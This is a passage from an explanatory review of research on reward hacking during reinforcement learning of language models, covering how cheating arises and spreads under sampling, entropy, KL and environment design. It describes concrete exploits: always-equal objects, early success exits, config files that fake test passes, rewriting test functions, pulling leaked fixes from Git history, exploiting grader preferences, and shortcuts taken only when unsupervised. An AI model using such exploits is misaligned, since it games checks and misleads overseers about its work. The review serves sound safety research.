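The o4-mini examples showed a model cheating, so they conveyed knowledge, skill and inclination, whereas text that only describes an exploit conveys mostly knowledge. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026) compared two ways of supplying such descriptions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used openly available models to reproduce an Anthropic experiment.

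The experiments used hard competitive programming problems and left three exploits open. A model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer would succeed. It could exit the program with a success code before the tests ran. Or it could add a configuration file that made the testing tool report a pass. The four models were Olmo 7B and 32B, whose developers publish the whole training process, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. The training algorithm was a variant of GRPO.

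In one set of runs, the prompt described the exploits in detail and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most of the three KL penalties tested (zero, 0.005 and 0.02).

In another set, the researchers left the three exploits out of the prompts and described them in about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and blog posts. They trained each model on these documents for two passes, then on 100,000 ordinary examples of following instructions, and then began reinforcement learning. They ran this twice per model. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

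A third set of runs combined the documents with the prompt descriptions by accident, because a misconfiguration carried the prompts over from the earlier runs. All four models learned to cheat here too. The GPT-OSS models trained on the documents could therefore carry out the exploits and learn to do so through reinforcement. With the documents alone, they evidently attempted the exploits too rarely to learn them, or succeeded in too few of their attempts.

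Golechha and colleagues also measured how the documents had changed the models before any reinforcement learning. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models mentioned the specific exploits in 25 to 30 percent of answers, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the same models without the documents. The documents had clearly taught the models about the exploits but had mostly not made them inclined to use them. On exploitable programming tasks with no hints in the prompt, the document-trained models cheated extremely rarely, though the models without the documents never cheated in the same test. Mild encouragement in the prompt raised the rate.

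In reinforcement learning, it can be decisive for an exploit to go from never observed to extremely rare, and that change may have been enough in the Olmo models. Golechha and colleagues still had to change the training settings to encourage exploration in the documents-only runs, including by increasing the group size. They had not needed these changes when the prompt described the exploits. Their comparison run had the exploits disabled, so it does not show whether Olmo would eventually have found one without the documents.

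The effect of the documents also depended on the prompt. When the prompt described the exploits explicitly, the document-trained GPT-OSS models tried them more often than the original GPT-OSS models, while the Olmo models generally did not. So the documents did make GPT-OSS more inclined to try the exploits, but only in a situation that never arose in the documents-only training. A model's starting rate depends on the setting, and a rate measured under one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate under another.

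In six further runs with Olmo 7B, the prompts kept the same description of the exploits but ranged from asking the model to cheat to telling it not to. The model learned to cheat in all six runs, and soonest when the prompt encouraged cheating. With one run per prompt, the exact order could be partly luck, but the overall pattern is what we would expect if a stronger inclination to cheat raises the starting rate of cheating when knowledge of the exploits stays the same.

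Documents can also directly change a model's inclination to exploit its rewards. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes training models on text that discussed the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to exploit its rewards but included no demonstrations. This training could make cheating more or less common. The preliminary result suggests a difference between text about how an exploit works and text about whether models like the one being trained use it. A pretraining corpus that covers recent AI research contains both.

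### Able but disinclined

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a largely unsuccessful attempt to produce cheating. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker identified solutions that passed only because of the flaw. The exploits ranged from inserting a certain string as a comment to altering the inputs from which the checker computed the expected outputs. Each problem description contained a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

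EleutherAI trained mainly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mixture of exploits, the training settings, and whether the models got a single attempt or repeated attempts with feedback. Unless the prompt explicitly asked the models to look for exploits, they learned to cheat very slowly or not at all. In the run EleutherAI shows, the gap between the flawed and secure scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the cheating, because some of the flawed checkers had too few tests and passed buggy programs that contained no exploit.

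The group then used supervised fine-tuning to find out what was missing. It trained four models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of the problems, while Qwen exploited less than 5 percent.

This comparison separates ability from inclination more clearly than any other in these experiments. The two models were about equally good at finding unfamiliar exploits on request, so skill can hardly explain why they behaved differently without a request. GPT-OSS carried a habit learned on some exploits over to others without being asked, while Qwen mostly did so only when the prompt called for it. The smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, failed to find many types of exploit even when asked.

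The fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. However, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some success at replacing a function with a fake version only after fine-tuning, even though the examples did not include that type of exploit. Training on some exploits can therefore add ability at others.

EleutherAI suspects that the reluctance it saw in Qwen after fine-tuning also explains the slow reinforcement learning. The link is plausible but indirect. The fine-tuning comparison used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the reinforcement learning mainly used smaller ones. At the time of writing, the group had not yet tested whether GPT-OSS would learn faster under the same reinforcement learning.

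### Why model families differ

The same model family can learn to cheat readily in one experiment and not in another. GPT-OSS failed to learn from documents in the UK institute's experiment but picked up cheating easily in EleutherAI's. Qwen 3 did not readily learn to cheat in EleutherAI's reinforcement learning, yet *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B learned to cheat in every run without any special preparation. In that experiment, the model solved programming problems and could cheat by redefining the function that tested its code. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09 percent of rollouts. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, rollouts that cheated outnumbered correct ones.

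Deng and colleagues used the same kind of loophole and also saw cheating become dominant in Qwen3-4B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* shows the behavior outside programming as well. Qwen3-4B learned to earn reward through sycophancy in a medical chat environment, and it exploited the scoring of biographies in another environment.

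The results on Qwen 3 may conflict because the exploits differed in how widely they applied. In *Steering RL Training*, each step sampled 256 rollouts, so at a starting rate of 0.09 percent, the model attempted the exploit about once every four steps. Each success reinforced an exploit that also worked on every other problem. EleutherAI's problems each had a checker that was vulnerable to only one type of exploit, so a success on one problem helped with most others only if the model generalized from it, and Qwen generalized poorly after fine-tuning. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a simple test would be to train the same Qwen model on EleutherAI's problems with a single exploit that works on all of them.

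Another possible explanation, especially for the split between Olmo and GPT-OSS, is the models' training histories. Golechha and colleagues gave the documents to Olmo models before any post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Their GPT-OSS models were the finished versions that OpenAI released. OpenAI's training may have made certain habits of honest problem-solving so dominant that even about 70,000 invented documents could not get the models to try the exploits.

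In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Wu and Tang chose two models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a standard part of model development. They wanted to avoid earlier reinforcement learning because they argue it could interact with the cheating under study or mask it.

Such earlier training could lower the starting rate if the checkers were sound, because only honest work would be rewarded. Training with a loophole can raise the rate, even for exploits that the model has not practiced. Khalifa and colleagues put Qwen2.5-7B through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the number puzzles, then tested it on HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model classified as cheating had risen from 3 to 38 percent. Most of these cheats hard-coded answers instead of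 altering a checking function. No one has yet tested whether training history explains the difference between Olmo and GPT-OSS, which would require a run that gives the same documents to a finished Olmo model.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that pretraining data matter too, and that the Qwen 3 models may have been slower to cheat on the puzzles because their data emphasized mathematics more. They also suspect that specialized training on code makes a model more prone to tamper with tests, but their own runs without fine-tuning give little support for this. Among the larger Qwen2.5 models, the coding version learned to cheat and the general one did not, but among the smaller ones the reverse was true.

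A model's ability explains only some failures to exploit. EleutherAI found that Llama models were much less able to find its exploits when asked. But making a checking function return "True" is easy, and Llama 3.2 3B readily learned to do it once cheats made up at least 5 percent of its examples. The larger Llama 3.1 8B still did not cheat after training on data with 1.2 percent cheats. The fixed-size experiment did not include this model, so a higher proportion of cheats might have changed its behavior too.

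Some of the differences may be due to chance, since when an exploit is rare enough, one model can find it during training while an identical model does not. Khalifa and colleagues do not report repeated runs for their eight models, and the UK institute ran each document-trained model only twice. Measuring the starting rates precisely would help, but it would not fully explain the differences. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher starting rate can take substantially longer to reach 50 percent cheating than one with a lower rate, so models must also differ in how much each success increases the chance of another.

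## Temperature, entropy and the number of samples

How often a model produces an exploit at the start of training depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. The same model can produce an exploit in 1 of 300 rollouts under one setting and 1 of 20,000 under another.

### Temperature

The temperature T changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the model draws one. If option i has probability p_i, its new probability is

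p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options. At T = 1 nothing changes. A higher temperature makes unlikely options more frequent, and a lower one makes them rarer. As T approaches zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

Suppose that at one point in a rollout the model either starts rewriting the tests or carries on honestly, and that rewriting has a probability of 0.1 percent. At T = 1.2 this becomes

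0.001^(1/1.2) / (0.001^(1/1.2) + 0.999^(1/1.2)) ≈ 0.32%

and at T = 0.7 it becomes about 0.005 percent. With 256 rollouts per step, the exploit first appears after about 2 steps on average at T = 1.2, 4 steps at T = 1 and 76 steps at T = 0.7. In a two-way choice, the temperature simply divides the log odds θ by T, so it changes rare options by a larger factor than common ones.

Most exploits take more than one choice. After deciding to rewrite the tests, the model still has to write code that works, and a high temperature makes mistakes more likely at every token. The next table adds further choices to the same 0.1 percent decision. Each added choice has a 99 percent chance of going right at T = 1, and one mistake ruins the exploit.

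| Further choices | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0052% | 0.1% | 0.32% | 0.99% |
| 50 | 0.0048% | 0.061% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 200 | 0.0039% | 0.013% | 0.0043% | 0.0001% |

With 50 further choices, raising the temperature to 1.2 still makes the exploit more likely, but by less than a factor of two. The gain disappears at about 100 choices, and with 200 the exploit becomes a third as likely. The calculation underestimates how likely long exploits are at the higher temperature, because a model can often recover from an odd word or a clumsy line of code.

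Raising the temperature hurts honest solutions in the same way, and they are often longer. If an honest solution needs 1,000 choices that each go right 99.9 percent of the time at T = 1, it succeeds in 37 percent of attempts at that temperature and in only 4 percent at T = 1.2. A high temperature therefore favors a very short exploit, such as a checking function that returns "True", because it makes the exploit more frequent and leaves fewer honest successes in its group.

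Many developers also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a set share, such as 95 percent. In the two-way choice above, the honest option alone exceeds 95 percent, so the model would never start rewriting the tests at that point. Deng and colleagues report using a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, these settings remove any option that starts below about 11 percent in a two-way choice. The exploit could still become dominant in their runs because a rollout has many points where a model could turn toward it, and the model is much less certain at some of them.

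These figures come from the sampling formula, and direct measurements of how temperature affects the onset of cheating seem to be scarce. Deng and colleagues recorded when cheating began in 325 runs and varied the learning rate, the KL penalty, the order of the tasks and the number of rollouts, but they list only one temperature. It would be useful to train the same model at several temperatures, with a short exploit in some runs and a long one in others. If the calculation is right, a higher temperature should make the short exploit appear earlier and could delay the long one.

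### Entropy collapse

The temperature usually stays fixed during training, but the model's own probabilities change. Researchers track how spread out they are with the entropy

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely. For a language model, they usually average it over all the tokens in a batch of rollouts.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling toward zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. On average, 73 percent of the loss came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates, along with 76 percent of the improvement in test scores. The scores R closely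 followed the formula

R = −a·exp(H) + b

with constants a and b fitted to each model and dataset. The formula implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls faster on prompts from the training domain than on other prompts. A run therefore explores most broadly in its first few hundred updates, and an exploit that has not appeared by then may become harder to find.

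To see how much harder, consider a choice between an honest method that works, a method that fails, and a very rare exploit that no rollout has yet contained. Let h be the honest method's share, and give each option its own parameter. The policy gradient raises the honest method's parameter and lowers the failing method's by the same amount, while the exploit's parameter stays put. The exploit's probability is then proportional to

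√(h(1 − h))

As the honest method's probability rises from 10 to 50 percent, the exploit becomes 1.7 times as likely, because it gains some of the probability that the failing method loses. As the honest method rises from 50 to 99 percent, the exploit's probability falls to a fifth of what it was. At 99.9 percent, it is a sixteenth of its peak, so the exploit takes 16 times as many samples, on average, to first appear. In a real model, shared parameters could further raise or lower the exploit's probability.

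Once an exploit is dominant, the same concentration helps keep it in place. If the exploit appears in 99.9 percent of rollouts, 99 percent of groups of eight contain nothing else and produce no update. If the developers then close the loophole, all eight rollouts in those groups fail, so the model still learns nothing from them. It can learn only when one of its rare honest attempts succeeds.

A test by Khalifa and colleagues gives some idea of how entrenched an exploit can become. Their 7-billion-parameter model, which had learned to cheat after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, cheated in 96.3 percent of cases under greedy decoding and in 85.0 percent at a temperature of 1. The rate barely changed for the model that had learned through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues take the 7B model's sensitivity to temperature as a sign that its policy had collapsed onto one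 kind of cheat, but a fully collapsed policy would behave almost identically at both temperatures. The 15 percent of cases without cheating at a temperature of 1 suggest that the model still had alternatives to cheating that further training could have strengthened.

### Why entropy falls, and when an exploit raises it

The change in entropy after an update depends on whether the rewarded options were already common. For the plain policy gradient, *CE-GPPO* (2025) gives the change as approximately

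ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, π·A)

where π is the probability of an option, A is its advantage, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. If the likely options are also the ones that score well, entropy falls. If a rare option scores well, entropy rises. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance during training and found that it stayed mostly positive, which explains the steady decline.

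An exploit that becomes common starts as a rare option with a high advantage, so it should raise entropy at first. In the two-way choice, entropy rises from 0.008 when the exploit has a probability of 0.1 percent to 0.69 at 50 percent, then falls back to 0.008 at 99.9 percent. Rising entropy would still be a poor warning sign, because if only one token in a 500-token rollout determines whether the model cheats, the average entropy rises by at most 0.0014, which is too little to notice among the other changes in a training run.

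### Competition between strategies

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study concentration at the level of whole solutions. They define a strategy as a group of rollouts that an update strengthens or weakens together. When they applied this definition to correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the groups largely matched what a person would call different methods of solution. If ν is a strategy's share of the rollouts on a task, its change in one training step is

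Δν = ηνf + ξ

where ξ is random noise and f is the strategy's fitness, meaning how strongly the average update over all the training tasks favors it. The average fitness, weighted by the shares, is zero, so a strategy can grow only at the expense of others.

The fitness f depends on what the model samples. For a lone exploit in the one-parameter case, f is p(1 − p)², which gives the same growth equation as the plain policy gradient and the same 1/p₀ wait. If f were constant, growth would be logistic and a rare strategy would have a short, logarithmic wait.

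The equation also covers reinforcement from other behavior, which the one-parameter case does not. Suppose honest work on some tasks involves editing configuration files, and rewarding those edits also makes the model more likely to edit the test configuration. The exploit's fitness then stays above zero even when no rollout contains the exploit, and the exploit's rate grows exponentially from the start. This could be one reason models with similar starting rates begin to cheat at different times.

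Huang and colleagues argue that GRPO and two related algorithms will, with high probability, concentrate nearly all rollouts on a single strategy. Their proof assumes that no two strategies have exactly the same fitness, and their estimate of how long this concentration takes doesn't account for near ties. These limitations matter for exploits because an exploit and an honest solution that both pass the tests earn the same reward. The theorem also doesn't establish which strategy the rollouts will concentrate on.

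The Mesh Learning experiments rewarded correct answers and did not study cheating. Under five common training recipes, accuracy rose and later dropped abruptly. The exception was a multiple-choice science test, which the paper attributes to the test having only four possible answers. Mesh Learning, the proposed remedy, uses another model to suggest four methods for each problem and adds a training term that supports methods that fall behind. With it, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7 percent on a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 43.3 percent under the best standard training method. The suggestions alone made little difference. An exploit missing from the suggestions would get no support from the added term, though it could still appear in a rollout and earn a reward.

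### Keeping rare choices alive

The oldest remedy for entropy collapse is an entropy bonus, a term that adds αH to the reward. In the one-parameter case, it changes the growth equation to

dθ/dt = η p(1 − p) [1 + α ln((1 − p)/p)]

When an exploit has a probability of 0.1 percent, an entropy bonus with α = 0.01 speeds up its growth by 7 percent, and one with α = 0.1 by 69 percent. Once the exploit passes 50 percent, the bonus works against it, but too weakly to stop it from dominating. Even with α = 0.1, the exploit would level off only at 99.995 percent.

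In a real model, the bonus also raises the probability of thousands of other unlikely tokens, most of which make no sense in context. Cui and colleagues found simple entropy bonuses ineffective, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) calls the tuning of a fixed bonus "notoriously brittle". *Scaling Up RL* also tested a bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below a target, which slowed the collapse but still requires someone to choose the target.

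Another remedy is to loosen clipping, which in many algorithms limits how much one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability to 20 percent of its current value in either direction. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, point out that under this limit a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise almost to certainty, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They raised the upper limit to 28 percent, which kept entropy higher and made the rollouts more diverse. They left the lower limit at 20 percent because loosening it would let updates push some tokens' probabilities to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a general version of this result in its title.

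An exploit that depended on one token and grew as fast as the clipping allowed would need about 35 batches to go from 0.1 to 50 percent under the usual limit and 26 under the higher one. Real exploits often grow too slowly for the limit to matter. In Prime Intellect's experiment, each appearance of "Tuesday" seems to have raised its odds by only about 5 percent. A higher limit would mostly speed up an exploit's growth once it already appears often, and would do little to shorten the wait before then.

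Cui and colleagues propose limiting updates only for the tokens that reduce entropy the most. Their Clip-Cov method ignores updates for a random selection of tokens with high covariance between probability and advantage, while KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to *Recipe*, in the documentation for the open-source training library verl, KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average test score from 45.8 to 52.2, while a higher clipping limit raised it to 47.2. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a report from practitioners, found that Clip-Cov slowed entropy collapse but did not always prevent it. In one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high, but accuracy fluctuated without lasting improvement.

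These researchers wanted to improve reasoning and did not measure cheating. But none of their methods distinguishes an unusual proof from an unusual way to fool a checker. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that rare solutions tend to appear where entropy is high, and its method rewards the model for uncertainty at those points. In an environment with a loophole, the same reward could help the model find the exploit.

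### When the good behavior is the rare one

Limited exploration can also keep a model from finding good behavior. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted simple grid games for language models. Each game gives the model an observed reward, and some also have a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO. Before training, all the models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score.

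In Island Navigation, the observed reward and the hidden score are the same. The model loses a point for every step, and the game ends when it reaches the goal or falls into the water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering until time ran out, so GRPO reinforced it. Reaching the goal was worth about 45 points, but only one run, with the 14B model, learned to do so reliably. The other models would have earned far more reward if they had sampled this behavior often enough.

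The evidence from the two games with a real exploit is less clear. In Boat Race, the models earned an observed reward of about 22 by stepping on and off one tile, without completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to exploration, since the models never sampled a full lap. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that completed laps without training on the game, earned only about 24. The smaller models would therefore have gained little reward by switching to the intended route, even if they had found it.

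In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that deducts points from the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always deducts them from the hidden score. In two of three runs, the 7B model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the 14B model reached about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the larger model also settled on the exploit before it found the safe route. But in the original game, crossing the tile loses 30 points and the supervisor is present half of the time. With those rules, a model that avoids the tile when the supervisor is present and crosses it otherwise would get about the same scores as the 14B model. The larger model may well have found the safe route and used it only when the reward favored it.

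Attempts to widen exploration did not solve these problems. An entropy bonus of 0.01 had no visible effect, and a bonus of 0.1 made the models incoherent. A prompt that encouraged the model to look for unexplored areas delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that an entropy bonus varies individual tokens, whereas finding a different route requires many consistent moves in a row. The temperature calculation for long exploits leads to the same conclusion.

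### Group size and tasks per step

If an exploit is equally likely on every task, the chance of sampling it depends only on the total number of rollouts per step, not on how developers divide them into groups. The next table shows that chance for an exploit with a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, using the batch sizes of four studies. (Some of them split one batch of rollouts into several updates.)

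| Study | Tasks | Group size | Rollouts | Chance of at least one exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues | 512 | 16 | 8,192 | 56% |
| Cui and colleagues | 512 | 8 | 4,096 | 34% |
| Deng and colleagues (default) | 16 | 16 | 256 | 2.5% |
| Çağatan and Zhao | 16 | 4 | 64 | 0.6% |

A small academic experiment can therefore miss an exploit that a large run with the same model and tasks would find within a few steps.

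When an exploit is much more likely on some tasks than on others, the chance that it appears in a training step also depends on how developers divide the rollouts among tasks. Suppose a model tries an exploit on only 1 percent of tasks, and in 10 percent of its rollouts on those tasks. With 512 rollouts per step, sampling 64 tasks eight times each gives a 31 percent chance of at least one exploit. Sampling eight tasks 64 times each gives only an 8 percent chance, because most batches include no vulnerable task. When a batch does include one, however, the 64 rollouts on that task usually contain several exploits.

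Larger groups also strengthen the update from a lone success, whose advantage in a group of size G is √(G − 1). Deng and colleagues found that larger groups can make exploits appear earlier, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of stronger updates from that of more rollouts. They raised the group size from 16 to as much as 64 while keeping 16 tasks per step, so the number of rollouts per step also rose up to fourfold.

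### The KL penalty

A KL penalty works against both exploration and concentration, because it pulls the policy back toward a reference model, usually the starting model. In the one-parameter case with a penalty of strength β,

dθ/dt = η p(1 − p) [1 − β(θ − θ₀)]

where θ₀ is the exploit's log odds in the starting model. The penalty has no effect at first, when θ equals θ₀. By the time an exploit has grown from 0.1 to 50 percent, its log odds have risen by 6.9, so a penalty of 0.001, the default in Deng and colleagues, slows it by less than 1 percent. A penalty of 0.02 slows it by 14 percent.

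The exploit stops growing when its odds are e^(1/β) times their starting value. For an exploit that starts at 0.1 percent, a penalty of β = 0.2 would limit it to 13 percent, but a penalty of 0.1 would let it reach 96 percent. At 0.02, the limit is too close to 100 percent to have any practical effect, which fits the UK institute's finding that models still learned to cheat under most of its penalties. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed penalty of this kind, a large enough difference in reward will concentrate the policy on one strategy.

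A penalty strong enough to contain the exploit would also restrict legitimate learning, because a legitimate method that starts at 0.1 percent and earns the same reward would also be limited to 13 percent. Yu and colleagues dropped the penalty, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning.

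## How the environment puts an exploit within reach

The same model can cheat often in one environment and almost never in another. The designer of a training task decides, often without noticing, which files and tools the model can use, whether it can see the tests, and what the prompt includes. These decisions determine how many unlikely actions the model must take before an exploit earns a reward.

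### Leftover solutions

In a common programming task, a model has to fix a bug in a real open-source project. The designer takes the project as it stood just before its developers fixed the bug, and rewards the model if its changes pass the developers' tests. SWE-bench is a well-known collection of such tasks.

Software projects usually come with a history of their changes, stored by a program called Git. If the designer copies the whole history, it includes the later fix for the bug the model has to repair. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports this problem in training environments whose history ran thousands of changes past the buggy version. A model could find the fix with one Git command, even without internet access.

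When a 9-billion-parameter model trained in these environments without a countermeasure, about 5 percent of its rollouts at step 10 used commands that accessed the later history. By step 200, 99 percent did, which added 0.30 to the average reward. The exploit appeared almost immediately because it took only one command, which programmers also use for ordinary reasons.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found the same leak in SWE-Bench-Pro, a related benchmark, where a model can come across the fix while exploring the project. Removing the later history lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 57.5 to 50.6 percent. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the leak in the official SWE-bench environments came from a bug that left the fixes in place.

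Solutions can leak in other ways. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied the answer from a leftover build folder or a second copy of the source code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that building a project with the reference solution applied can leave such files behind. In one of its examples, a model tried to download the latest version of the project. Deliberate screening also found many exploits that the existing cleanup had missed and that had not appeared in training, so an environment can contain exploits that no rollout has yet used.

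Restricting access can greatly reduce exploits without changing the model. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use tools, hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent without making correct solutions less common.

### Three unlikely choices

Suppose the tests sit outside the model's working folder. To cheat, the model has to look outside the folder, check whether it can edit the tests, and rewrite them. If it makes each choice 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the exploit's starting rate is

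0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. If the designer puts the tests in the working folder, the model no longer has to make the first choice, and the rate rises to 1 in 400. If the prompt also mentions that the tests are editable, the rate is 1 in 20.

To see how this affects the onset, let each choice have its own parameter and probability p_i, and let only the complete exploit earn a reward. The plain policy gradient then gives

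dp/dt = ηp² Σ_i (1 − p_i)²

where p is the probability of the whole exploit. The table assumes 256 rollouts per step and a learning rate η of 1.

| Choices left to the model | Starting rate | Average steps to first sample | Steps of growth to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 32 | 3,142 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 2 | 250 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 25 |

Removing one choice makes the exploit 20 times as frequent but shortens the time it takes to grow only about 13-fold, because each success reinforces every choice that led to it. An exploit that requires several choices therefore grows faster than an equally rare one that requires a single choice. A single choice with a probability of 1 in 8,000 would take about 8,000 steps to reach 50 percent.

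Real choices are rarely independent. For example, a model that has looked for the tests is probably more likely than usual to edit them. If the first choice has a probability of 5 percent and each of the other two then follows half of the time, the exploit's starting probability is 1 in 80. Putting the tests in the working folder makes the first choice unnecessary and raises that to 1 in 4, again a 20-fold increase. The size of the increase depends only on the probability of the choice that the environment removes, so a designer can do the most harm by removing the least likely one.

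Training on honest work can have a similar effect. If an exploit required three independent choices, and learning to find bugs raised the probability of the first from 5 to 50 percent, the exploit would become ten times as likely, even if no rollout had contained it yet.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested how hiding an exploit affects how often models use it. Five language models played Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, with access to a simulated file system that included a file containing the answer. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt gave the file's location. At harder levels, the file was deeper among decoys, and at the hardest it was also encrypted, with the key in another folder. The models cheated less often as the levels got harder. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when the prompt gave its location and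 never at any other level, even when listing the current folder would have revealed it.

Each model played each level only 30 times, so a model that never cheated in those games could still have a true cheating rate of almost 10 percent, which is very high for reinforcement learning.

### When a mistake is enough

Some exploits need no unusual choice, because the tests accept ordinary mistakes. *Arctic-SWE* describes using a language model to examine 17,861 programming tasks that had already passed the standard checks, partly by writing wrong solutions and running the tests on them. The model rejected 30 percent because their tests were too loose. One task asked for a repair to a function that inverts the colors of an image. The test called the function but ignored the result, so returning the image unchanged earned the full reward.

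Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such mistakes in the data used to fine-tune a coding model, which contained only solutions that had passed their tests. Among 873 that differed from the reference solution, a language model judged 60, or 6.9 percent, to be wrong. A second language model put the rate at 10 percent, and no human reviewed the solutions. Some of the solutions judged wrong looked deliberate, such as one that recognized the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. Others could have been oversights, such as a program that loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have.

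When an ordinary mistake earns a reward, the exploit starts out as common as the mistake and may appear immediately. But the most common exploit at the start need not be the one that spreads. In a second environment built by Deng and colleagues, the prompt showed example tests, and passing them was enough for full reward. Among rollouts that passed only the examples, flawed attempts at a real solution were fairly common at first, while clear hard-coding of the expected outputs was much rarer. Hard-coding still came to dominate, probably because it works on every problem with visible examples.

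### Graders with a hidden preference

For open-ended work such as writing and medical advice, developers often have a language model grade each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. These graders can favor superficial features, and the policy can learn to produce them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they plant a known preference in the grader and observe when the policy begins to exploit it.

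In CHERRL, one grader scores the response from 0 to 1 on a rubric, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a planted feature. Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of feature: certain words, a fixed format, a warm tone and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on each feature using two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

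Wang and colleagues define the onset using two signals, each smoothed over five steps. One is the average gap between the reward with the bonus and the reward without it. The other is the share of top-scoring responses that contain the feature. For each of 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15 to 30 percent, they found the first step at which both signals passed. They took the most frequent result as the onset. Since each bonus is worth 0.5, these gaps mean that 16 to 24 percent of all responses earn it, well below the 50 percent threshold that Deng and colleagues use.

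| Dataset | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

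The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with good responses during the first 60 steps, before any of these onsets. It is above 1 if the feature is more common in good responses (those scoring above 0.5 on the rubric) than in the rest, and below 1 if it is less common. For example, if half of the responses without self-praise were good, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean about 35 percent of those with self-praise were good.

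Wang and colleagues suggest that this relationship explains the onset times. A feature that often appears in good responses gets reinforced along with them, while one that tends to appear in poor responses has to spread despite the low rubric scores those responses receive.

Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio goes with a later onset in all three runs, but the pattern is weaker across datasets. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and write that the relationship held at every bonus size. Their figures contradict this if we compare the two runs with each other. With a bonus of 1.0, the preference for certain words on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the preference for a fixed format on VerInstruct (0.87 against 0.95), but its onset came earlier, at step 70 instead of 262. The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 0.3.

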